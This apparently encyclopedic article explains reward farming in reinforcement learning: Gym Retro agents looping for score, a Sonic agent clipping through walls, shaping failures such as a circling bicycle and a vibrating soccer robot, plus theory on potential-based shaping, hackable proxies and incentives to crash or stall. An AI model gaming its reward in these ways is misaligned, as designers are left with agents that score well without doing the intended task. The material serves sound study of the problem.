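# Reward farming: how agents exploit reward functions by dying early or repeating rewarded events

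## What reward farming is, and the Gym Retro case

Reward farming is a failure in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. The program collects reward by repeating a rewarded event, by dying or stopping early, or by prolonging its run, without doing the task its designers intended. Many of the best-known examples come from video games, where researchers often use the game's score as the reward. Players already used "farming" to mean repeating an easy, well-rewarded action instead of getting on with the game. The AI company OpenAI applied the term to learning programs in 2018, after converting many old console games for research.

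### The vocabulary, in one small game

A hypothetical platform game has a single level. The character starts at the left edge, and a flag stands at the right edge, 200 steps away. An enemy patrols near the start, and a new one appears in the same place a few seconds after the player defeats it. The player gets 10 points for defeating an enemy, 5 for collecting a coin and 100 for reaching the flag.

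The agent is the learning program. At every step it receives information about the state of the game, often just the image on the screen, and chooses which buttons to press. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose in each situation, and training adjusts that rule. After each step the reward function gives the agent a number, which here is the rise in the score since the previous step, so it is zero on most steps. An episode is one run of the game. It ends at a terminal state, such as touching the flag or falling into a pit, and no reward counts after that.

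Training tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount the sum. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the character defeats one enemy at step 20, takes a coin at step 50 and touches the flag at step 200. Without discounting, the return is 115. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, the enemy contributes 8.2, the coin 3.0 and the flag 13.4, for a total of 24.6. The flag's reward is ten times that of an enemy, but from the starting position it is worth less than the reward for defeating two nearby enemies.

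The designers of this game want the character to reach the flag. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for that goal, and it is a reasonable proxy as long as the agent picks up points on its way across the level. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a racing-game boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race. It explains that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

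An agent can farm this level in different ways depending on the reward function. If the reward is the score, the agent can stay near the start and defeat the same enemy each time it reappears, which is repetition. If the designers add a penalty of one point per step to hurry the agent along, an agent that has not learned to reach the flag can stop its losses by walking into the pit, which is early ending. If the designers instead give the agent one point for each step it survives, it can stand in a safe corner until the clock runs out, which is stalling. An agent may also stall to delay a penalty that comes at the end of the episode.

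In each case the agent does well as measured by its reward, which distinguishes farming from incompetence. An untrained agent also walks into pits and runs in circles, so an observer who sees only the screen cannot tell a farming agent from an untrained one.

### The loops in Gym Retro

Gym Retro is a software platform that turns console games into environments for reinforcement learning. OpenAI released a beta version in April 2018 and the full version on 25 May, with over 1,000 games for machines such as the Sega Genesis, the NES and the Game Boy. OpenAI's announcement, *Gym Retro* (2018), reports under the heading "Reward farming" that while building the platform, the developers found "numerous examples" of games in which the agent learned to farm for rewards instead of completing the game's implicit mission. They defined reward as the increase in game score.

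Two video clips illustrate the passage. One is from *Cheese Cat-Astrophe Starring Speedy Gonzales* (1995), a platform game. According to StrategyWiki's page on the game, the player must outwit the cat Sylvester and rescue the stolen cheese supply and Speedy's girlfriend. The other clip is from *Blades of Vengeance* (1993), in which a fantasy warrior fights through large levels with a boss at the end of each. In both clips, the character moves in an endless loop because, according to OpenAI, doing so earns reward rapidly.

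The same reward rule works well in some other games. In the space shooter *Gradius*, the player scores points for every enemy shot and survives mostly by dodging, which suits an agent that acts frame by frame. The algorithms of the time failed at games with rare rewards or games that require planning more than a few seconds ahead. This contrast helps explain the loops. In a platform game with a long route and a quick source of points nearby, the agent finds the points early in training and may never find the rest of the route.

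The passage is weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't report the two agents' scores, how quickly the loops earned points, which event earned them, or which algorithm the agents used. It also doesn't count the affected games, and "numerous" out of a thousand could mean twenty or three hundred. It doesn't compare the agents' scores with that of a player who completes either game, so we can't tell whether the loops were the highest-scoring way to play. Agents sometimes settle on policies that are poor even by their own reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that not all of the well-known examples are optimal behaviour under the proxy. The passage also describes no agent that dies on purpose or cuts an episode short, so it supports claims only about loops.

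It does establish that the behaviour occurred in more than one game, under a reward that the developers had chosen in good faith and applied widely.

### How a scenario sets the reward and the ending

Each game in Gym Retro comes with a small file, the scenario, that fixes the reward function and the conditions under which an episode ends. A second file lists where in the console's memory the game keeps quantities such as the score and the number of lives. The documentation for people who add new games, Gym Retro's *Game Integration*, explains how the two combine. At every step the platform reads the listed variables, by default takes the change in each since the previous step, multiplies each change by a coefficient and adds up the results. A rise and a fall can have different coefficients. The scenario can also add a fixed reward, or subtract a fixed penalty, at every step:

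reward at a step = Σ (coefficient × change in variable) + step reward − step penalty

In the documentation's sample game, the shooter *Airstriker*, the only term in the reward sum is the change in score times 1.0. The episode ends when the game-over variable equals 1 and the number of lives is zero.

These few settings can produce every form of farming. A score term rewards repetition wherever the game gives points for the same event more than once. The fixed step reward encourages stalling, and the fixed step penalty encourages an agent to end the episode early if it has found no better way to stop the losses.

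The guide describes the ideal reward as one point for beating the game, since an agent could maximise that only by beating it. But existing algorithms make no progress with so distant a reward, so the integrator has to pick one that is easier to get and should lead to the same result. The guide calls the score "often a good choice", except in games where the player can gain unlimited score by standing in one place and attacking the same enemy as it respawns. For those games it recommends an alternative reward, but warns that alternatives are specific to each game and tricky to get right. The guide describes a mechanism for repetition, which the announcement's clips do not, but it doesn't name *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* or *Blades of Vengeance*, so attributing the loops in those two games to a respawning enemy would be a guess.

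The ending condition needs similar care. If a game offers the player a chance to continue after dying, the guide tells integrators to make sure the episode ends before the agent can accept. Otherwise death would not end the episode, and an agent could keep collecting points through any number of lives. The guide also recommends a simple, reliable condition that is slightly wrong, such as ending the game with one life left, over one that sometimes ends the episode by mistake between levels.

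Gym Retro's *Getting Started* offers a script for checking a finished scenario. It presses random buttons and prints the reward, so the integrator can see whether the reward function "isn't too generous". This catches a scenario that gives reward for accomplishing nothing, but it is a weak check against farming, because random play will hardly ever enter a loop that takes some skill to reach. Only a trained agent would find such a loop, and by then the researcher has already chosen the reward.

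OpenAI has since stopped work on *Gym Retro*, and its code repository has been read-only since 29 May 2026. The *Game Integration* documentation for Stable Retro, its maintained successor, still contains the warning, including the respawning enemy.

### A reward that closed the loop

OpenAI had already used a different kind of reward in the same project. The Retro Contest, which ran from 5 April to 5 June 2018, asked entrants to write algorithms that could learn unfamiliar levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games quickly. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest's benchmark. The total reward at any moment depends on the character's position rather than the points on the scoreboard. It is proportional to how far right of the starting position the character is, scaled so that the end of every level is worth 9,000. Reaching the end also earns a bonus, which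 starts at 1,000 and falls linearly to zero at 4,500 steps, about five minutes of play. An episode ends when the character passes the end of the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 steps.

Under this rule, an agent earns nothing by running back and forth. If the character runs right far enough to gain 500 points and then returns to where it started, it loses those 500 points, so its total before discounting is unchanged. The same is true of any route that ends where it began, because the reward tracks the character's position.

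It also has a drawback, because many Sonic levels require the player to turn back. Nichol and colleagues trace a successful path through the second act of Labyrinth Zone, where the character runs right, has to go left for a while and then needs more time to regain its earlier total reward. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to complete the detour. At 15 steps per second that is 300 to 450 steps, and with γ = 0.99 (the value they used for the PPO training algorithm) a reward on the far side keeps between 1 and 5 per cent of its weight. The loss from going left is immediate, so the raw reward favours an agent that stays at the turning point, which would be stalling to put off a loss. Nichol and colleagues do not report an agent doing it for that reason, but they call the immediate rewards deceptive. For their own learning agents, they changed the rule to reward only getting further right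 than the character had been before in the same episode. The agent then loses no reward when it retreats, and still gains none for covering old ground. They report a sizable gain in performance.

Discounting also shrinks the completion bonus. A run that finishes in one minute, or 900 steps, earns a bonus of 800 points. With γ = 0.99, that bonus is worth about 0.09 points at the start of the level, roughly a hundredth of the reward for a single step of steady running. *Gotta Learn Fast* notes in a footnote that discounting may keep agents from using the bonus.

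Closing the loop did not produce agents that finish levels. Human players averaged 7,438 on the test levels. The best learning agent, which had first practised on the training levels, averaged 3,128, and PPO without that practice averaged 1,489. These agents mostly failed to learn the route, and they were not farming reward.

OpenAI's contest announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), shows a third exploit, in which a policy trained with PPO slips through the walls of a level to move right and reach a higher score. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* reported that the contest's AI had instructions to raise its in-game score by defeating enemies and collecting rings. But according to the technical report, the reward was based on distance, and the "score" in OpenAI's caption is best read as the benchmark score. The agent therefore made real progress by the measure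 the designers cared about, but it did so through a flaw in the game that they had not thought to fix.

### Reward hacking, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

The wall exploit involves no repetition, early ending or stalling, so it is not reward farming. It belongs to the wider class of reward hacking, in which an agent gains high reward by a route its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides that class into two types. In the first, which includes the score loops, the reward is flawed, and the agent's behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but misses their purpose. In the second, which includes the Sonic wall exploit, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a glitch or a missing constraint. A new reward function can remove the incentive to loop, while stopping the wall exploit requires a fix to the game. The division is not sharp, because a respawning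 enemy is also a feature of the environment, and a programmer could stop the farming by removing it.

Skalse and colleagues give reward hacking a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the small platform game, suppose the true reward is 1 for reaching the flag and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. One policy reaches the flag with 115 points. Another defeats the first enemy thirty times, never leaves the area, and ends with 300. The true reward ranks the first policy higher and the score ranks the second higher, so the score is hackable. The main theorem on hackability covers the case where the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random with any probabilities.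 Every proxy is then hackable unless it ranks all policies just as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The theorem shows that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but not that training will find that change, and in *Gradius* the score evidently worked well enough.

Specification gaming is broader still, because the objective need not be a reward in the technical sense. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and give the everyday example of a student who copies homework to get a good mark. On this reading, reward farming is a kind of reward hacking, which is a kind of specification gaming.

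Writers disagree on whether "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" mean the same thing. *AI Finds A Way* treats them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and "specification gaming" for what they do once in use. Readers who compare figures from different papers have to check which sense each paper uses.

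"Farming" is a rarer word, and its meaning varies less. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, defines it as gaming a positive reward cycle in the world, for example by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again because each pick-up earns reward. The definition covers only repetition, and Metoyer puts agents that run out the clock in a separate category. Metoyer also distinguishes farming from wireheading, where the agent tampers with its own reward channel. The looping agents in Gym Retro raised their scores without tampering with the score counter, which worked as its programmers had built it.

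Goal misgeneralisation can look much like reward farming on screen but has a different cause. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned that following the expert earned reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that took the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the replacement too, and continued even as its own reward turned negative. The reward function was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its companion, which matched the intended goal only while the companion took the spheres in the right order.

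The record of rewards distinguishes the two failures. A farming agent receives reward for what it does, and a better reward function can remove that reward. The sphere-follower was losing reward under a function that was already correct, so fixing its behavior would mean changing something else, such as the range of companions it met in training. A clip of a character running in circles could show either failure, or an agent that has learned very little. The loops in *Cheese Cat-Astrophe* and *Blades of Vengeance* count as farming because OpenAI reports that they earned reward.

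## Theory: when repeating an event pays more than finishing

If training works as intended, an agent that can either circle for points or finish its task will learn to do whichever has the higher return. Which return is higher depends on the size and frequency of the repeated reward, the size of the final reward, how far away the final reward is, and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. OpenAI did not publish these figures for the looping agents in Gym Retro, so this section uses an invented example.

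### The value of a loop

Suppose a loop pays r points every k steps, and the episode goes on for ever unless the agent reaches the goal. The payments arrive after k steps, 2k steps, 3k steps and so on, so the return from looping is

L = rγᵏ + rγ²ᵏ + rγ³ᵏ + … = rγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ).

The short form follows because multiplying the series by γᵏ gives the same series without its first term, so L − γᵏL = rγᵏ. If the agent instead goes straight to the goal, it collects a single prize R after n steps, worth Rγⁿ.

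Let the loop pay 1 point every 5 steps, and let the goal pay 100 points and lie 50 steps away. The returns at several discount factors are:

| Discount factor γ | Finishing | Looping for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| 0.999 | 95.1 | 199.4 |
| 0.9999 | 99.5 | 1,999.4 |

Looping gives a higher discounted return than finishing at both ends of the table, for different reasons. At γ = 0.9, a prize 50 steps away keeps about half a per cent of its value, while a point 5 steps away keeps more than half. A higher γ preserves more of the prize's value, and finishing becomes the better choice at about γ = 0.926.

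Farming becomes worth more than finishing again when γ rises above about 0.9978. A reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The loop yields 0.2 points per step on average, so it is worth roughly 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999. The prize comes only once and is worth at most 100 at any discount factor. A more far-sighted agent farms in this range because it gives nearly full weight to an endless stream of small rewards.

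A larger prize moves the crossing point but does not remove it. With a prize of 1,000, finishing returns 951 and repeating the event returns 199 at γ = 0.999, but at γ = 0.9999 finishing returns 995 and repeating returns 1,999. This is awkward for designers, because raising γ is the obvious remedy for an agent that ignores a distant goal.

In an endless episode, an agent that benefits from farming has no reason to stop and finish. If the agent takes one turn of the loop, comes back to where it started and then finishes, its return is γᵏ(r + Rγⁿ). This beats finishing at once exactly when L is greater than Rγⁿ. The agent then faces the same choice again, so if the first turn is worth taking, the next one is too, and the agent never leaves.

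### What a time limit changes

In practice, most episodes have a limit of T steps, so looping to the end earns only L(1 − γᵀ). At γ = 0.999 and a limit of 500 steps, that comes to 78.5, less than the 95.1 for finishing. Looping earns more than going straight to the goal only if the limit exceeds about 650 steps.

But with a limit, the mixed plan can earn more than finishing at once. If γ = 0.999 and the limit is 200 steps, the agent can loop for 150 steps, which earns 27.8, and then walk to the goal. It arrives on the last step, when the prize is still worth 81.9, for a total of 109.7. The agent spends three quarters of the episode farming, but a designer who checks only whether it reached the goal would record a success.

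This plan requires the agent to know how much time is left. If the agent chooses its actions from the screen alone and the screen shows no clock, it can't tell the tenth turn of the loop from the thirtieth, so it can't leave at the right moment. A limit of 50 steps would leave no time for farming, but a single mistake on the way would then keep the agent from reaching the goal in time.

### Two bonuses that went wrong

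Designers often create the loop themselves by adding smaller rewards along the way when a reward at the goal alone is too distant for the agent to learn from. This practice is called reward shaping.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first attempts, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote, in an account quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

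A lap with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle up to 40 metres closer to a distant goal, then takes it the same distance away. The agent received a bonus for moving closer during the first half of each lap and no penalty for moving away during the second.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports a similar failure in a soccer-playing robot. Its designers had sensibly added a reward for touching the ball, since a player without the ball can't score. The robot learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. Its loop was about as short as a loop can be, much shorter than the bicycle's full lap, and a shorter loop earns more because the reward comes more often. At γ = 0.99, a point every 5 steps gives a total discounted reward of 19.4, and a point every 2 steps gives 49.3.

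Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for every step between positions and earns 100 for the final step into the goal. To help the agent learn faster, a designer adds 3 points for each step to the right. A step to the right now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent that shuttles between two positions gains 1 point on every round trip. Going to the goal earns 106 points in total. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent can eventually earn more than that by shuttling, and its total keeps growing.

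### A bonus that the agent can't farm

Ng and colleagues traced such failures to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Add up this bonus over a path of m steps, with the usual discounting:

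[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵐ⁻¹[γΦ(sₘ) − Φ(sₘ₋₁)] = γᵐΦ(sₘ) − Φ(s₀).

Each state between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so the two terms cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the terms for the first and last states remain, so the agent can't raise the total by changing its path between them.

Without discounting, a path that ends where it began has a total bonus of zero. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step to the right still earns the extra 3 points, but a step back now loses an extra 3. A round trip loses 2 points, as it did without a bonus. The progress reward for *Sonic* used the same idea, with the character's position as the potential.

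With discounting, the bonus for a cycle is slightly different from zero, but repeating the cycle still earns no more than any other endless path. A cycle of k steps from state s has a total bonus of (γᵏ − 1)Φ(s). If Φ(s) = −10 and γ = 0.99, a five-step cycle earns a bonus of +0.49. The discounted sum of this bonus over endless repetitions is exactly 10. Every other endless path from s also earns a total bonus of 10, because γᵐΦ(sₘ) goes to zero as m grows, leaving only −Φ(s).

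The proof that the best policy stays the best takes only a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward R and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here E is the average over the states s′ that might follow, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

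Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus included, with Q − Φ in place of Q. So the bonus lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, optimal or not, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

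The factor γ in the bonus is easy to leave out, but omitting it can give the agent an incentive to stall. The plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals the safe bonus plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. At γ = 0.99, the agent therefore gets an extra point for every step it spends in a state with a potential of 100.

Ng and colleagues also show that a designer who knows nothing about the environment has to use the potential form to be safe. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the environment. Other bonuses can be harmless in particular environments, as the one-sided bonus for the bicycle would have been on a track where the bicycle could only go forward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers the case where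 the task is known, and characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve its optimal policies.

The theorem also doesn't help when the original reward is flawed, because it guarantees that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. If the designers of a platform game use the score as the basic reward, and an endless supply of enemies makes looping the best policy, then looping remains the best policy under any potential they add.

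### Potentials where an episode ends

The telescoped sum contains a term for the last state, γᵐΦ(sₘ). This term shrinks toward zero in an endless task, but it remains in a task with episodes, where the agent's actions determine which state comes last.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of what can go wrong. From a state with potential 0, the agent can enter one of two terminal goal states. The first gives no reward and the second gives 100, but the designer has carelessly assigned the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. With the bonus, entering the first yields 1,000γ and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore does better by entering the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

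Grześ reports that giving no bonus on the final step, a fix he had suggested in earlier work, doesn't solve the problem. The states just before the two goals can also have unequal potentials, in which case the agent would collect the difference one step earlier.

The repair that works is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The sum is then −Φ(s₀) for every episode, which the agent can't influence. An agent that has moved through states of rising potential loses the whole gain on the last step. In the example, both goals now have a potential of zero, and the agent correctly prefers the one with a reward of 100.

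Time limits make this rule easy to break. When an episode times out, the agent's current state counts as terminal for that episode, even if it is an ordinary state in the middle of the level. Its potential must be zero in that episode, though Grześ notes that it can keep its usual value in episodes that continue past it.

A single terminal state doesn't remove the problem if γ is below 1, because the leftover term still depends on when the episode ends. The agent has a reason to finish sooner if the terminal state's potential is positive and later if it is negative. A fixed step penalty can have a similar effect, because it is equivalent to giving every state the same potential without setting it to zero at the terminal state.

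### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Potential-based shaping adds to a reward that is already correct. Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy can replace the true reward altogether.

A proxy is unhackable only if it and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, which is far stricter than requiring them to have the same best policy. In the loop example at γ = 0.99, if the true reward is the prize of 100 alone and the proxy also counts the loop's points, finishing at once is the best policy under both. A policy that reaches the goal in one run out of five and earns nothing in the rest is worth 12.1 under either reward. Looping forever is worth 19.4 under the proxy and nothing under the true reward. An agent that switched from this policy of occasional success to looping would raise its proxy reward and stop reaching the goal, so the pair is hackable.

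Considering only good policies doesn't make the proxy safe, because the two rewards can rank policies near the top differently. An agent that takes one turn of the loop and then finishes gets 58.5 under the proxy and 57.5 under the true reward. An agent that goes straight to the goal but reaches it in only 96 runs out of 100 gets 58.1 under both, so it ranks lower than the looping agent under the proxy and higher under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that only an identical or a constant ranking is safe over the set of all policies. They prove that the same is true for policies within any margin of the best, however small, and for policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

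The reason is easiest to see when the agent can choose a policy at random at the start of a run and keep to it. Suppose that a proxy and a true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst. If the agent plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise, its expected return under either reward rises linearly with λ. Any third policy has the same expected return under the proxy as one of these mixtures, say the one with λ = 0.4, and the same expected return under the true reward as one of them. If the second mixture is different, say λ = 0.6, then the mixture with λ = 0.5 has a higher expected return than the third policy under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. So if the two rewards never disagree about which of two policies is better, each policy must match the same mixture under both, and the two rankings are identical.

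This argument only works for an agent that remembers the coin toss. For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues use a different proof. It covers any set that contains at least one policy together with every small adjustment of that policy's action probabilities.

Safe proxies exist when the set of policies is more restricted. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight possible policies. Each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner strictly prefers. Rewarding only the attic makes the proxy hackable, since it then ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

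The two-room proxy is safe only if the robot is restricted to the eight fixed policies. If the robot can randomise, it could clean the attic half the time, which both the proxy and the owner would score at 0.5. Always cleaning the kitchen would score 0 under the proxy but 1 with the owner. The proxy therefore prefers the policy the owner likes less, which makes it hackable. Many learning algorithms adjust action probabilities, so they can mix policies in this way.

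Skalse and colleagues state that any finite set of policies has a safe proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly. Define a policy's visit counts as the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The result fails if the visit counts of all the policies in the set lie on one straight line. For example, if a set has only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, a proxy can only rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally. The first copies the true ranking, the second is unsafe, and the third is constant. The main conclusions still hold after the correction, and the paper also derives the impossibility result in a different way.

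The same paper proves a parallel result for agents that plan with the right reward but a slightly inaccurate model of their environment. A longer horizon makes this problem worse too. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities of what happens next. If 1/(1 − γ) is below √(ε/δ), one policy cannot beat another by more than ε in the model while losing to it by more than ε in reality. With δ = 0.0001 and a tolerance ε of 1 point, the guarantee holds for discount factors below 0.99. At γ = 0.999, δ would have to be below 0.000001.

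A guarantee that a proxy is unhackable can be useful even if it covers very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the policy that is optimal under the proxy and a fixed reference policy. So if the proxy rates the optimised policy above the reference, the optimised policy's true return is at least as high as the reference's. The guarantee covers only this comparison, which is the one a designer cares about most, and the proxy and the true reward can still disagree about any number of other policies.

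*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability over all policies "clearly too restrictive" as a standard, because a proxy can meet it only by matching the true reward up to scale. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should require the proxy to have been reasonable to begin with, and should set a threshold for the true reward, below which the behaviour counts as hacking. This seems right for judging a particular agent, because nearly every useful proxy fails the stricter standard, including ones that cause no trouble in practice.

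Skalse and colleagues largely concede this, calling their definition "arguably too strict". It counts cases where the proxy undervalues a policy as well as cases where it overvalues one, and the first kind is mostly harmless. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue that policy. They suggest that later work should weigh each disagreement by how likely the agent is to encounter it during training.

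### What a learner finds

None of these theorems describes training. Ng and colleagues' result concerns the best policy, but a learner starts with a poor one, improves it gradually, and may stop far from the best.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studies algorithms that keep running estimates of Q. He proves that, for several of them, adding a potential-based bonus produces the same updates as leaving the reward alone and starting the estimates from the potential. The bonus therefore acts like a first guess at Q. A good guess saves a great deal of exploration, but a bad one can send the learner to the wrong places for a long time, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

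In the loop example with γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 60.5 and looping 19.4. Suppose the agent has two buttons, only one of which is right at each step, and a wrong press sends it back to the start. Pressing at random, it completes the five steps of the loop on one attempt in 32 and the fifty steps to the goal on about one in 10¹⁵. Even a partly trained agent that knows the way has to reach the goal in about a third of its runs before heading there gives a higher return than looping. An agent that has only ever found the loop will keep looping, although finishing would give it about three times the return under the reward it was trained on.

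## Theory: when ending the episode is the best move

An agent can exploit a loop only if some event gives reward more than once, but it can also raise its return just by changing the length of the episode. Whether a shorter or longer episode helps depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale.

### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to the reward at every step. A run of 5 steps gains 5c and a run of 50 steps gains 50c, so the constant can change the ranking of policies if the agent can influence how long a run lasts. The ranking doesn't change if all runs have the same length, because they all gain the same amount.

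In a maze where each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends at the exit, a 5-step route returns −5 and a 50-step route returns −50, so the best policy takes the shortest way out. Adding 2 to every step's reward changes those returns to 5 and 50, and the best policy then never leaves the maze. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that shifting the step reward to +1 changes the task from reaching the goal to avoiding it.

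Adding c can change the ranking because the terminal state in effect gives a reward of zero at every later step, and c isn't added to those zeros. If the agent kept receiving c after the episode ended, every run would gain the same total, c/(1 − γ), and the ranking would stay the same. Because the agent instead receives zero after the episode ends, a step penalty can favour ending early and a step reward can favour stalling.

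The constant c is especially easy to get wrong when a program learns the reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. If the clips are equally long, adding c to every step raises both totals equally, so the choices contain no information about c. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a closely related method in which an arbitrary constant can decide whether ending the episode is desirable. It solves this by continuing each finished episode with endless steps of zero reward, which gives the learner a fixed zero to compare other rewards with. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deliberately makes all learned rewards negative in its landing task, where ending the episode usually means success, so each extra step lowers the agent's total reward.

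Researchers can also add an ending that the task doesn't have. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2023) covers methods that test many policies and save computing time by stopping unpromising trials early. In its pendulum task, every step has a negative reward, no lower than −16.27. A policy that applies no force leaves the pendulum hanging, so the program soon stops the trial, after only a few penalties. If a policy swings the pendulum up and balances it, the trial runs to the end, and the penalties from the swing-up give it a worse total. The search may therefore favor policies that get stopped early. Adding 16.28 to each step's reward fixes this, because the total can then only rise with time.

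### A chase in which crashing pays

In an invented pursuit game, the agent earns 10 points for catching its prey, loses 0.1 for every second of play and loses 1 for crashing into a wall. A chase lasts 20 seconds, succeeds with probability p and ends the episode either way, so it returns 10p − 2 on average. Driving straight into the wall takes one second and also ends the episode, for a return of −1.1. Crashing therefore gives the higher average return whenever p is below 0.09.

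Suppose the prey is so fast that no policy can catch it more than one time in twenty. The best chase then returns −1.5, which is less than crashing returns, so crashing is optimal. A better learning algorithm would only learn to crash into the wall more reliably.

Now suppose that a skilled agent would catch the prey eight times in ten. Chasing could return 6, but a beginner that succeeds one time in fifty gets −1.8 from it and does better by crashing. Let q be the share of episodes in which the agent chases. Its expected return is

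J = −1.1 + q(10p − 0.9).

At p = 0.02, every increase in q lowers the return, so training reduces q. An increase in p raises the return at a rate of 10q, so the incentive to get better at chasing shrinks as chases become rarer. Once q reaches zero, the policy is at a local optimum, where no small change raises the return, although a large one would add 7.1 points.

The agent at the true optimum will keep crashing until the designers change the reward or the game. Slowing the prey down or starting the chase closer to it may be enough for the agent at the local optimum, because once practice has raised p above 0.09 on the real task, chasing earns more than crashing under the original reward.

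*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plots a false optimum of this kind for an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep upright. Ending an episode when the agent strays too far from the desired states typically speeds up learning greatly, because the program wastes less time on hopeless runs. But if rewards are negative, it also creates new optima at which the controller ends the episode as early as possible. The paper recommends either a penalty for ending the episode or a survival bonus, a positive reward for each step the agent stays alive. According to the paper, earlier work hadn't stressed the danger enough.

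Each remedy can go too far. In the pursuit game, a crash penalty above 1.9 makes crashing worse than even a hopeless chase. But if the designers set the penalty at 20 and a beginner crashes by accident in three chases out of ten, accidents subtract an average of 6 points per chase. Unless p exceeds about 0.6, the agent then does better to sit still for the full 20 seconds than to chase, so it stalls instead of ending the episode early. A survival bonus can also reward stalling. If the agent gains 0.1 per second instead of losing it, and an episode can last five minutes, a catch after 20 seconds returns 12, while never catching anything returns 30.

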